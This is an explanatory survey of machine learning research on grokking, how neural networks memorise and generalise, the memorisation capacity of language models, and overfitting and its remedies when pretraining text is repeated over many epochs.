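Grokking does not require a deep network. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in Gaussian processes and linear regression, and *To Grok Grokking* (2026) proves that the delay in linear regression with weight decay can be made arbitrarily long. A delay can arise because, as the previous section showed, gradient descent on the training loss never changes the part of the weights perpendicular to the training inputs. If that part starts large, the model can fit the training data quickly but still predict badly on other inputs until weight decay shrinks it. With a step size of 0.1 and a decay strength of 0.001, weight decay takes about 46,000 steps to shrink it from 10 to 0.1.

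The order also depends on how strongly the pattern shows up in the inputs. Suppose the papaya model receives softness as ±0.01 instead of ±1, which gives the shared weight far less influence, and all the labels are correct. With 1,000 papayas, the individual weights account for 91 per cent of the fit, and the prediction for a new papaya is 9 per cent of the right size. With 100,000 papayas, the shared weight accounts for 91 per cent of the fit, because so many examples push it in the same direction.

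Something similar probably happens in modular arithmetic. When every number is a separate symbol, nothing in the input shows that 5 is next to 6, so examples have little in common until the network builds a useful representation. Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random code of 14 binary digits instead of its own input, which made the examples harder to memorise. Training and test accuracy then rose together on the same task, addition modulo 113. Conversely, Miller and colleagues induced grokking by adding irrelevant inputs.

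The starting weights also matter. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic. Varma and colleagues explain that the delay on ordinary data came from very large starting weights. A network with such weights memorises quickly, then takes a long time to shrink them. They also expect sharp late jumps to be less common in realistic tasks. Modular addition has one general solution that a network learns slowly and one memorised solution that it learns quickly, with nothing in between, whereas a language model needs many separate skills, which it learns at different speeds.

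## Can a network memorise and generalise at the same time?

In the grokking experiments, a network first memorised its training examples and later replaced the memorised answers with a rule. But many tasks have no rule that covers every case, so a network has to memorise and generalise at the same time. Most English verbs form the past tense with "-ed", and a network that has learned this can apply it to verbs it has never seen. Nothing about "go" predicts "went", so the network has to memorise that form.

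### Measuring memorisation one example at a time

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* defines the score behind counterfactual memorisation, which separated the lookup table from the straight line in the nineteen-number example. For the label of example i in a dataset S, it is

mem(i) = P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S] − P[f(xᵢ) = yᵢ after training on S without example i].

The probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting weights.

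Averaged over training examples and possible training sets, this score equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy, because its second term is the accuracy on an example the network has not seen (strictly, for a network trained on one example fewer). The Inception network had 100 per cent training accuracy and 85.75 per cent test accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels, so its average memorisation score was about 0.14. By this definition, it memorised a fair number of labels and still generalised well.

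### Why rare cases are worth memorising

Suppose that a papaya's variety alone determines whether it is tasty, and that half of the varieties are tasty, with no pattern to which ones. Fifty common varieties each make up 1 per cent of the market, and 5,000 rare ones each make up 0.01 per cent. If a newcomer tastes 100 papayas, on average 68 will be the only one of their variety in the sample, about 18 from common varieties and 50 from rare ones.

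One learner memorises every verdict in the notes, while another tosses a coin for any variety that appears there only once. Both toss a coin for varieties that aren't in the notes.

| | Memorises every verdict | Tosses a coin for once-seen varieties |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0% | 34.0% |
| Population loss | 33.9% | 43.4% |
| Generalisation gap | 33.9% | 9.4% |

The learner that memorises everything has a much larger gap but makes fewer mistakes on new papayas. Nearly all of its advantage comes from memorising the 18 papayas of more common varieties, each of which reduces its error by half a percentage point. Memorising the other 50 reduces its error by only a quarter of a point in total. The learner can't tell the two groups apart from the notes, so it must memorise 50 nearly useless verdicts to get the 18 useful ones.

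Feldman proves a general version for learners that do not know in advance how common each category is. The expected error exceeds the lowest achievable error by at least τ times the expected number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong, where

τ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]

and α is the frequency of a randomly chosen category. This τ is the expected frequency of a category that has turned up exactly once in n examples. For the papayas it is 0.0028. The coin-tossing learner gets 34 of its 68 once-seen papayas wrong, and 34 × 0.0028 gives the difference of 9.5 points in the table.

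Memorising matters most when the data has a long tail, with many rare categories that together make up a large share of it. In a Zipf distribution, the i-th most common category has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 categories and n = 50,000 examples, about 17 per cent of the examples are the only one of their category, and each one that a learner fails to fit adds about 0.47/n to the expected error. With ten possible labels, a learner that does not fit these single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

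The argument also implies that a learner should fit the label of an example it has seen only once if that label is more likely to be right than any other, even though some of these labels will be wrong. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, explains that during training, mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable from useful examples of rare groups. If a category has many other examples, though, the learner can infer the correct label from them, and fitting a wrong one can do harm. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), adds that memorising may hurt when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to more typical datasets.

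This is a stronger claim than benign overfitting, which says only that fitting noise can be harmless.

### The test on real images

In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory on photographs. Leaving out one image at a time would have taken millions of training runs, so they trained thousands of networks, each on a random 70 per cent of the images. For each image, they then compared the networks trained on it with those trained without it.

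On ImageNet, about 32 per cent of the training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random images. The memorised images therefore contributed slightly more to test accuracy than average ones. If memorising only stored useless noise, removing these images should have lowered accuracy less than removing random ones.

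The theory also predicts that training on a single image can improve accuracy on particular test images. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images in which the network memorised the training image, and training on it raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, or 2.9 per cent of the test set. For 1,298 of these test images, only one training image had an effect of this size.

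CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in a hundred categories, had 1,015 pairs. When Feldman and Zhang removed the training images in these pairs, overall test accuracy fell from 76.06 to 73.52 per cent. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14 to 45.38 per cent, which accounts for nearly all of the overall drop. The memorised images therefore helped the network classify a few similar test images and made little difference elsewhere, as the theory predicts.

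Some of this benefit is an artefact of data collection. When a training image's effect on a test image exceeded 40 points, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series. CIFAR-100 contains many near-duplicates, and memorising them would help less with truly new photographs. But more than 80 per cent of the effects were below 40 points, and most of those pairs were unrelated photographs of similar objects.

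Arpit and colleagues found that dropout reduced the fitting of random labels with little effect on accuracy when the labels were real, which seems to contradict the theory. Feldman replies that almost all the regularised networks still fitted the real training labels nearly perfectly, but reached a test accuracy of at most 78 per cent. By his definition, they were still memorising many labels.

Training methods that protect privacy by limiting the influence of any single example also provide evidence that memorisation can help generalisation. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, one such method reached 82.7 per cent accuracy, against 92.8 per cent for the same model without the protection. Private training also adds noise, so reduced memorisation may not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The drop tends to be larger for groups with few examples, which fits the long-tail explanation.

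Memorised examples may also help with new combinations of rare features, an extension that *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) proposes.

### When fitting the noise helps and when it harms

In *Is Memorization Helpful or Harmful?*, Cheng and Barber (2026) derive thresholds for linear regression with at least as many weights as examples. Here "memorising" means reaching a training loss far below the noise variance σ².

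The simplest example is a single measurement y of an unknown number, with noise of variance σ². If the number comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance V, the best estimate is y·V/(V + σ²). Its expected squared distance from the measurement, which is the training loss, is σ⁴/(V + σ²). With V = 1 and σ² = 0.1, the training loss is 0.009, so the best estimate nearly repeats the measurement, including its noise. With σ² = 10, the training loss is 9.1, almost as large as the noise variance, and an estimate that repeated the measurement would be far less accurate.

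For other distributions, Cheng and Barber show that V and the Fisher information J both matter. V is now the average squared size of the true values at the training inputs, and J measures how sharply the probability density of those values changes.

- If σ² is at most 1/J, the best predictor has a training loss of at most J·σ⁴. When σ² is far below 1/J, this is a tiny fraction of the noise, so memorising is necessary.
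- If σ² is at least V, a training loss below σ² − V always makes predictions worse than the best possible. When σ² is far above V, overfitting is harmful.

The two thresholds coincide for a normal distribution. If only a few weights matter, 1/J is usually tiny, so memorising is necessary only when there is almost no noise. Between the thresholds, the best amount of fitting can go up and down as the noise grows. The best amount of memorisation therefore depends on the problem as well as the network.

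### Rules and facts in the same training set

*The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a learner that has to both generalise and memorise. Each input x is a list of d independent normal random numbers. With probability 1 − ε, its label follows a rule, the sign of w*·x for fixed hidden weights w*. Otherwise, its label is a "fact", a random +1 or −1. The learner doesn't know which labels are facts.

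For the learner, this is the familiar problem of noisy labels, except that it is scored both on new inputs that follow the rule and on the facts it was meant to memorise. A learner that ignored the facts as noise would do well on the new inputs but get half the facts wrong.

When the number of examples n and the number of inputs d grow in a fixed ratio, a small set of equations determines the error rates for both memorisation and generalisation exactly. Farné and colleagues solve these equations for linear classifiers, kernel machines, and networks with a fixed random hidden layer. The linear classifier can't both memorise the facts and learn the rule well. Increasing regularisation, up to a point, helps it learn the rule but makes it fit fewer of the facts.

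Widening the random hidden layer relaxes this trade-off. The network can reach lower error on both the rule and the facts at once, and a wide enough network can memorise every fact. In the limit of infinite width, the network becomes a kernel machine whose similarity function has two parts. The linear part, of strength μ₁², learns the rule. The remaining part, of strength μ⋆², makes each input similar almost only to itself, because two random inputs in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular. It works like the individual weights in the previous section's papaya model, which each stored one verdict without affecting new papayas.

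Under squared loss, regularisation of strength λ affects rule learning in the same way as the non-linear part, because only their sum λ + μ⋆² matters for new inputs. They have opposite effects on the facts, however, which the non-linear part stores and regularisation suppresses. The best balance for the rule is

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁² · (π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1).

If μ⋆² alone equals the right-hand side, then without regularisation the predictor recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any of these kernels can. For ε = 0.1, this requires μ⋆²/μ₁² to be about 0.94. The kernel for ReLU units has a ratio of only 0.36, so it needs some regularisation to learn the rule as well as possible, and that regularisation makes it get some facts wrong. A kernel with a ratio above 0.94 recalls every fact but learns the rule less well.

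With ε = 0.1 and about 2.2 examples for each number in the input, the balanced kernel gets 20.8 per cent of new inputs wrong, compared with 20.1 per cent for the best possible method, so perfect recall adds little error here. The kernel's disadvantage grows with more data, because four times as many examples halve its error but cut the best possible error to a quarter. Nobody knows whether a network can match the faster rate and still recall the facts.

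Farné and colleagues also trained convolutional networks on 6,144 CIFAR-10 images, in which cats and dogs had their true labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. They then froze each network's hidden layers and refitted the output weights with different amounts of regularisation. With random hidden layers, the output weights that classified new cats and dogs best got many of the cars wrong. With the hidden layers of a trained four-layer network, the best output weights got every car right. This is encouraging, but cars look quite different from cats and dogs, so the network could separate the facts (cars) from the rule examples (cats and dogs) more easily than in the theoretical model, where the two look alike.

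### How many bits can a language model store?

*How much do language models memorize?*, by John Morris and colleagues (2025), measures memorisation by comparing a trained language model with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data. A model that gives a text probability p can encode it in −log₂ p bits. If a passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 150 with the trained one, the trained model has 50 bits of unintended memorisation of that passage. If the trained model needs at least as many bits as the reference model, the amount is zero. A correct answer to "What is 2¹⁰⁰?" need not count as memorised, because a reference model that can do the arithmetic would predict it too.

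Random sequences contain no patterns to generalise, so everything a model stores about them is memorisation. Each sequence in these experiments had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, or 704 bits. As the researchers added sequences, the total stored rose and then levelled off. A network with 6.9 million weights levelled off at about 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 sequences. Measurements across many networks give the capacity mentioned earlier, about 3.6 bits per weight.

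At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with one billion weights can store 3.6 billion bits, or 450 megabytes. This is an extrapolation, because the largest networks trained on random sequences had about 20 million weights. Morris and colleagues also point out that training may not find the best weights, so their measurement is a lower limit on capacity.

When a random dataset exceeds the model's capacity, the total amount memorised stays the same and the model stores less about each sequence. With real text, unintended memorisation rises with the size of the dataset until the model reaches capacity, then falls as general patterns replace details of individual passages. Test loss is highest when the dataset's information content is near the model's capacity, and falls as the dataset grows further. Morris and colleagues suggest that once a model can no longer store passages separately, it has to store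 what they share.

However, a network can generalise before its memory is full. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, small transformers learned modular division without delay, even when they had room to memorise the whole training set. This happened when learning the rule took fewer epochs than memorising the same amount of random data. Larger models memorised faster, and beyond a certain size they memorised first and generalised later.

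Estimates of capacity also vary with the data and the training. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues, 2026) reviews work on invented biographies by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li, who found that capacity depended heavily on how many times the model saw each fact.

| What the model had to store | Bits per weight | Capacity of a billion weights |
|---|---|---|
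| Random token sequences | 3.6 | 450 MB |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 1,000 times | 2 | 250 MB |
| Invented biographies, each fact seen 100 times | 1 | 125 MB |
| Random labels, small transformers | 0.785 | 98 MB |

Most studies find that the amount a network can memorise grows in proportion to its number of weights. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate, based on this relationship, that a model would need about a trillion weights to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 epochs. Basareh and colleagues object that such studies used too little training and too little tuning of settings. They trained one-layer transformers for up to 40,000 epochs on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France". The width needed to memorise N facts grew only with the logarithm of N, for N between 45 and 49,920.

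The logarithm in this result applies to the width, but the model also has a table with one row of weights for every entity and relation, and that table grew with the number of facts. Random facts are incompressible, so the total number of bits in the weights must grow at least in proportion to N, as the capacity theorems require. The result therefore does not mean that a billion weights can store vastly more than 450 megabytes.

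### Word-for-word reproduction

At 3.6 bits per weight, a modern language model's capacity is tiny compared with its training text. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, which works out at about 0.002 bits of storage per token. Such a model can't have memorised most of its text, but it can have memorised some passages completely.

In a common test for memorisation, researchers give a language model 32 tokens from a training document and check whether it continues with exactly the next 32. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) applies this test to Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion weights and finds that much of the memorisation happens early in training.

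Repetition makes exact reproduction more likely. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) gives an example of a passage with a repetition count of 128. Given the preceding 100 tokens, a model had a 0.71 probability of producing the next 32 exactly. But repetition does not guarantee reproduction. *Don't Forget!* includes a control group of sequences that occurred more than five times in the training data but that the final model did not reproduce.

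Networks can also memorise rare content that is not repeated. Morris and colleagues removed all duplicates from their text and found that the passages with the rarest words were typically the most memorised. One model trained mostly on English could reproduce a whole Japanese passage when given a single token. This resembles Feldman's long tail, since the model had few similar passages from which to learn a shared pattern.

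*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues that the share of text a model memorises rises with the logarithm of its size, so each doubling in size adds about the same amount. In the fill-in-the-middle study, a model with 3 billion weights reproduced more text than one with 1 billion and also did better on other tasks, so memorisation and generalisation increased together.

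*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) finds the same effect of model size for books. Models reproduced much more of *The Great Gatsby* than of *Orlando*, which even the largest model had barely memorised. Exact matching can miss memorisation. In one passage the study tested, the model corrected a typing error in the training text, so the probability of an exact copy was zero, but the probability of a copy with at most five small changes was 0.86. Tests can also indicate memorisation where there is none, as the "John Doe" example showed.

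A model can reproduce some of its training text exactly and still have a good held-out loss, because the loss is an average over all the text. Suppose a model with a billion weights trains on 20 billion tokens and memorises 1 per cent of them perfectly. If its loss is 3 bits per token on everything else, including new text, its training loss is 2.97 bits per token, only 0.03 below its held-out loss, although it can reproduce 200 million tokens. Storing them takes about 600 million bits, a sixth of the model's estimated capacity. This may also help it predict new text, because a licence or a famous poem that appears hundreds of times in the training text will probably appear in new text as well.

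## Do large language models overfit their training text?

A language model that trains on each passage only once has little opportunity to overfit. But if it trains on the same text repeatedly, its loss on unseen text eventually rises, and larger models usually reach that point sooner. Most of the evidence on repeated text dates from 2025 and 2026, when researchers began to plan for a shortage of new text.

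### Training on each passage once

In a single pass, each batch is held-out data until the model trains on it. Training software records the loss on each batch just before the model updates on it, so the training loss is close to a held-out estimate. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, rely on this when they use final training loss to compare models trained for one epoch.

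The finished model's loss on its training text is slightly lower because it has trained on every passage, but the difference is small because the model can memorise only a limited amount. With a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, a model trained on 20 tokens per weight can reduce its loss by at most about 0.18 bits per token through memorising. For the model in the previous section, with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, the limit is about 0.002 bits per token.

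Duplicates make the recorded loss too low, and they can also make the model worse. In *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models*, Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 to 344 million weights on text in which repeated documents supplied 10 per cent of the tokens, and varied how many different documents made up that share. For the largest model, the loss on new text was highest when about 4.5 million tokens appeared roughly 155 times each. A model trained without repeats would have reached the same loss with 67 per cent of the computation. Repeating fewer documents more often generally did less damage, as did repeating more documents less often. *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) had already reported severe damage from repeating a small fraction of the training data.

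Fine-tuning also reopens the gap between training loss and loss on unseen text. After the main training run, developers often train a model for several epochs on a small set of selected examples, so most of the losses they record are on examples the model has already seen. Repeating examples need not make the model worse. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that, for the same number of training steps, many epochs on a few examples of step-by-step reasoning can work better than one epoch on many more.

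### Why repetition has returned

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites figures showing that web text grows by about 3 per cent a year, while the computation used for training grows fourfold each year. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per weight, a developer with four times the computation would use twice as many weights and twice as many tokens. If a developer has just enough text today to train in one pass, then after five years at these rates they would need 32 times as many tokens but have only 16 per cent more text, so they would make about 28 passes over it.

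Chudnovsky and colleagues say the high-quality public text used for the largest models is already exhausted. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026), Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues say raw text is abundant but becomes scarce once filtered for quality, especially in fields such as mathematics and in less widely used languages.

Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training language models for up to four epochs, or passes through the text, was nearly as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, according to *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025). In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens by how many fresh tokens would have lowered the loss by the same amount. A token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 fresh tokens. The average value of repeated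 tokens fell to half a fresh token after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per weight in total, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per weight.

### Validation loss over many epochs

In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained a model with 85 million weights on 10 million to 100 million tokens of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web pages. The model overfit, with validation loss reaching its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rising while training loss kept falling.

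They also trained 18 models of different sizes on the same 100 million tokens. The best number of epochs fell from 21 to 6 as the models grew from 11 million to 680 million weights. The larger models overfitted sooner but generally reached a lower validation loss.

*The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) describes the U-shaped curve of validation loss as the sum of two simpler curves, the training loss and the gap between validation and training loss. In its experiments, which repeat a small specialised dataset during pretraining, the training loss falls as a power of training time and the gap grows as another power. Validation loss falls as long as the training loss falls faster than the gap grows.

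The studies disagree about how adding text affects the best number of epochs. In the experiments by Yang and colleagues, the best number fell from 14 to 9 as the text grew from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Chai and Xiong's results suggest the opposite effect. With the text fixed at 1 billion tokens, the best number fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million weights to about 4 for one with 2 billion. When the text grew in proportion to the model, the best number stayed near 4 at every size from 23 million to 1.2 billion weights. Since enlarging the model alone lowers the best number, the additional text must have raised it.

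The difference may come from how the two teams measured. Yang and colleagues measured validation loss at many points during one long run with a constant learning rate. Chai and Xiong trained a separate model for each number of epochs and lowered the learning rate towards the end of each run. They warn that ranking the options by measurements taken partway through a run can give the wrong order.

The gap between a model's loss on new text and its loss on training text is, by itself, a poor guide to overfitting. Chai and Xiong trained models on the same text the same number of times, but in different orders. Repeating each portion many times in a row, instead of once per epoch, raised the loss on new text by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a large amount, yet almost eliminated the gap.

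### A scaling law with a penalty for repetition

A scaling law predicts the loss of a model from its size and the amount of training text. Let N be the number of weights, U the number of unique tokens and R the number of epochs after the first. The simplest law that Lovelace and colleagues propose is

L = E + A/N^α + B/(U·(1 + R))^β + P·R·N/U,

where E, A, B, α, β and P are constants fitted to experiments.

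- E is the loss that remains however large the model and however plentiful the text, because the next word is never fully predictable.
- A/N^α is the cost of having too few weights. It shrinks as the model grows.
- B/(U·(1 + R))^β is the cost of too little training. It counts every repeated token as if it were fresh.
- P·R·N/U is the penalty for overfitting. It doubles if the number of repeats or the number of weights doubles, and halves if the amount of unique text doubles.

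In a single pass over the data, R is zero and the law reduces to the Chinchilla law. As the data is repeated, the third term falls more and more slowly while the penalty grows steadily, so the loss must eventually rise.

The law of Muennighoff and colleagues can't produce such a rise in loss. It replaces the number of training tokens with an effective number, U·(1 + R*·(1 − e^(−R/R*))), where R* is a fitted constant. If R* were 15, even endless repetition would count as no more than 16 times the unique text, and the predicted loss would level off. Kim and colleagues point out that Muennighoff's team knew of this discrepancy and left out most of the overfitted runs when fitting the law.

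Lovelace and colleagues fitted their law to hundreds of models with 15 million to 1 billion weights, trained for up to 16 epochs on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens. Even the version with one extra constant, P, fitted much better than Muennighoff's law, both on these models and on the runs Muennighoff's team published.

They also tested the laws by training the model that each one predicted to be best for 250 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The table gives the results as perplexity, which is e raised to the loss in nats. A perplexity of 23 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 23 equally likely tokens.

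| Law | Weights | Epochs | R·N/U | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 280 million | 12 | 12.3 | 25.31 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 500 million | 7 | 12.0 | 23.91 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 700 million | 5 | 11.2 | 22.90 |

The difference between the first and last rows is 0.10 nats per token. The simple penalty is almost the same for all three models, because with fixed computation a larger model trains for fewer epochs and R·N/U barely changes. The recommendation in the last row came from a version of the penalty with four constants, P·R^δ·(N/U^γ)^κ. The fitted δ is above 1, so each further epoch adds more to the penalty than the one before.

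Chai and Xiong found the same combination of quantities in separate experiments. Compared with the same amount of fresh text, repetition raised the loss by about 0.02·(R·N/U)^1.07 bits per byte, where R is the number of repeats after the first pass, N is the number of weights and U is the number of unique tokens. For a model trained on 20 tokens per weight in total, the formula implies that four epochs do little harm, raising the loss by about 0.01 bits per byte (roughly 0.03 nats per token), while sixteen do serious harm, raising it by about 0.29 bits per byte.

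### Remedies

Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay from the usual 0.1 to 1.0 reduced the constant P by about 70 per cent. It also made the loss slightly worse in a single pass, so it helps only when there is enough repetition. Kim and colleagues trained models on 200 million tokens and found that, under the usual settings, one with 1.4 billion weights did worse than one with 600 million weights, even with the best number of epochs for each. The loss fell steadily with model size when they used stronger weight decay, about 30 times the usual value for the largest models.

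**Averaging.** Several models trained on the same text from different random starting weights make partly different errors. In the regression model that Yang and colleagues analyse, the expected error of K averaged models is

shared error + (individual error)/K.

Averaging models reduces the errors specific to each one, which grow late in training, but it cannot remove errors due to the text they all share. In their language-model experiments, four averaged models beat a single model of twice the width by 0.16 nats per token with the same amount of computation. Those models were trained without weight decay, and most configurations were run only once. Kim and colleagues found that averaging still helps after tuning weight decay, and that three averaged models with 300 million weights each did better than the team's estimate for a single model of unlimited size.

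Averaging predictions takes a lot of computation because every model has to be run. Kim and colleagues therefore trained one model with 300 million weights on the original text and on text generated by eight averaged models. This single model kept 83 per cent of the improvement from averaging. *q0* (2026) instead reduces the computation needed for training, by averaging snapshots saved during training runs.

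*Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (Min, 2026) found that smaller batches delay overfitting, probably because they make each training step noisier. For a model with 1.5 billion weights and 1 billion unique tokens, smaller batches raised the best number of epochs from 8 to 20. It rose to 32 when Min also packed the documents into new sequences in every epoch, used the same weights for input and output tokens, and applied weight decay to those shared weights.

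Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered the training text itself in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*. Replacing 15 per cent of the input tokens with random ones delayed the best epoch from 16 to 28. Combining milder replacement with reversed text and training the model to predict tokens further ahead gave the lowest loss. Some alterations did not help, such as varying the prediction distance uniformly, up to five tokens.

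A diffusion language model learns to fill in randomly hidden tokens. Each epoch hides different tokens, so the model has something new to predict when it sees the same passage again. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, reported that such models overtake ordinary next-token models when unique text is limited and training is long enough. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with strong weight decay for both kinds of model, and the advantage disappeared.

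The losses in different rows of the following table are not comparable with one another, because the models and texts differ.

| Change | Study | Weights | Unique tokens | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay | Xu and colleagues | 257 million | 100 million | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Averaging eight models, on top of strong weight decay | Kim and colleagues | 300 million each | 200 million | 3.57 | 3.32 |
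| Batches of 64 sequences instead of 512 | Min | 1.5 billion | 1 billion | 3.12 | 2.98 |
| Random token replacement | Chen and colleagues | 150 million | 75 million | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Masked inputs, on top of strong weight decay | Xu and colleagues | 1.4 billion | 100 million | 3.35 | 3.32 |
| Diffusion, usual weight decay | Xu and colleagues | 257 million | 100 million | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Diffusion, strong weight decay | Xu and colleagues | 257 million | 100 million | 3.42 | 3.48 |

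The diffusion model's figure in the last row is only an upper limit on its loss, so the row does not prove that diffusion is worse. But most of diffusion's earlier advantage seems to have come from comparing it with a poorly regularised next-token model. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) likewise attributes the benefit mainly to randomly hiding tokens, and finds that next-token models can match it with dropout and weight decay. Diffusion models also overfit eventually, and *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* estimates that they need two to five times as much text as next-token models in a single pass.

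In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models, each with 470 million weights, on different mixtures of next-token prediction and diffusion. Each model trained on 32 billion tokens. When these were 128 repeats of the same 250 million tokens, the best mixture averaged 19.1 on nine language tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, while next-token training alone averaged 9.4. With no repetition, the best mixture averaged 26.9 and next-token training alone 26.1.

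These models used the usual weight decay of 0.1, and those of Chen and colleagues used even less, so some of the gains from mixing and from altered text might disappear under stronger weight decay. Xu and colleagues found that masking inputs helped even with stronger weight decay, and they estimate that the gain is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

### How far the findings carry

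Most of the next-token models in these studies had at most 2 billion weights and trained on a few billion unique tokens or fewer, whereas large models train on trillions. If the penalty for repetition depends on R·N/U, the ratio of weights to unique text matters more than size. For a model with a trillion weights, trained for 16 epochs on 15 trillion unique tokens, R·N/U would be 1, and Chai and Xiong's formula would give a penalty of about 0.02 bits per byte. For a model with 8 billion weights and the same text, the penalty would be about 0.0001. The models in the small experiments overfit severely because they had far less text per weight than either of these.

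But these figures extrapolate the formula to models thousands of times larger than those it was based on, and U may be hard to define at that scale. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) finds that as models grow, passages with the same meaning but different wording act increasingly like exact duplicates. A large collection would then contain less unique text for a large model than for a small one. The paper also finds that a limited supply of unique documents does little harm to small models, but that the harm grows rapidly with model size.

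The best number of epochs also depends on the kind of text. Chai and Xiong trained a small model on 200 million tokens of one kind of text at a time. After 16 epochs, the loss on computer code was well above its minimum, but the loss on books had not risen.

Advice based on models of one size can fail for models of another. Samuel and Charpentier expected their best mixtures to work for larger models, because earlier work had suggested that overfitting does not depend on model size. Lovelace and colleagues, Yang and colleagues, and Chai and Xiong have since found that it does depend on size when the text is fixed. Kim and colleagues predict that their reduction in the text needed will persist with larger datasets, but they tested only up to 1.6 billion tokens.

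Some remedies may also be too slow for the largest models. Small batches require many training steps, which have to run one after another. Min estimates that a model with 70 billion weights and 10 trillion unique tokens would need more than 20 years of training to come close to its best loss.
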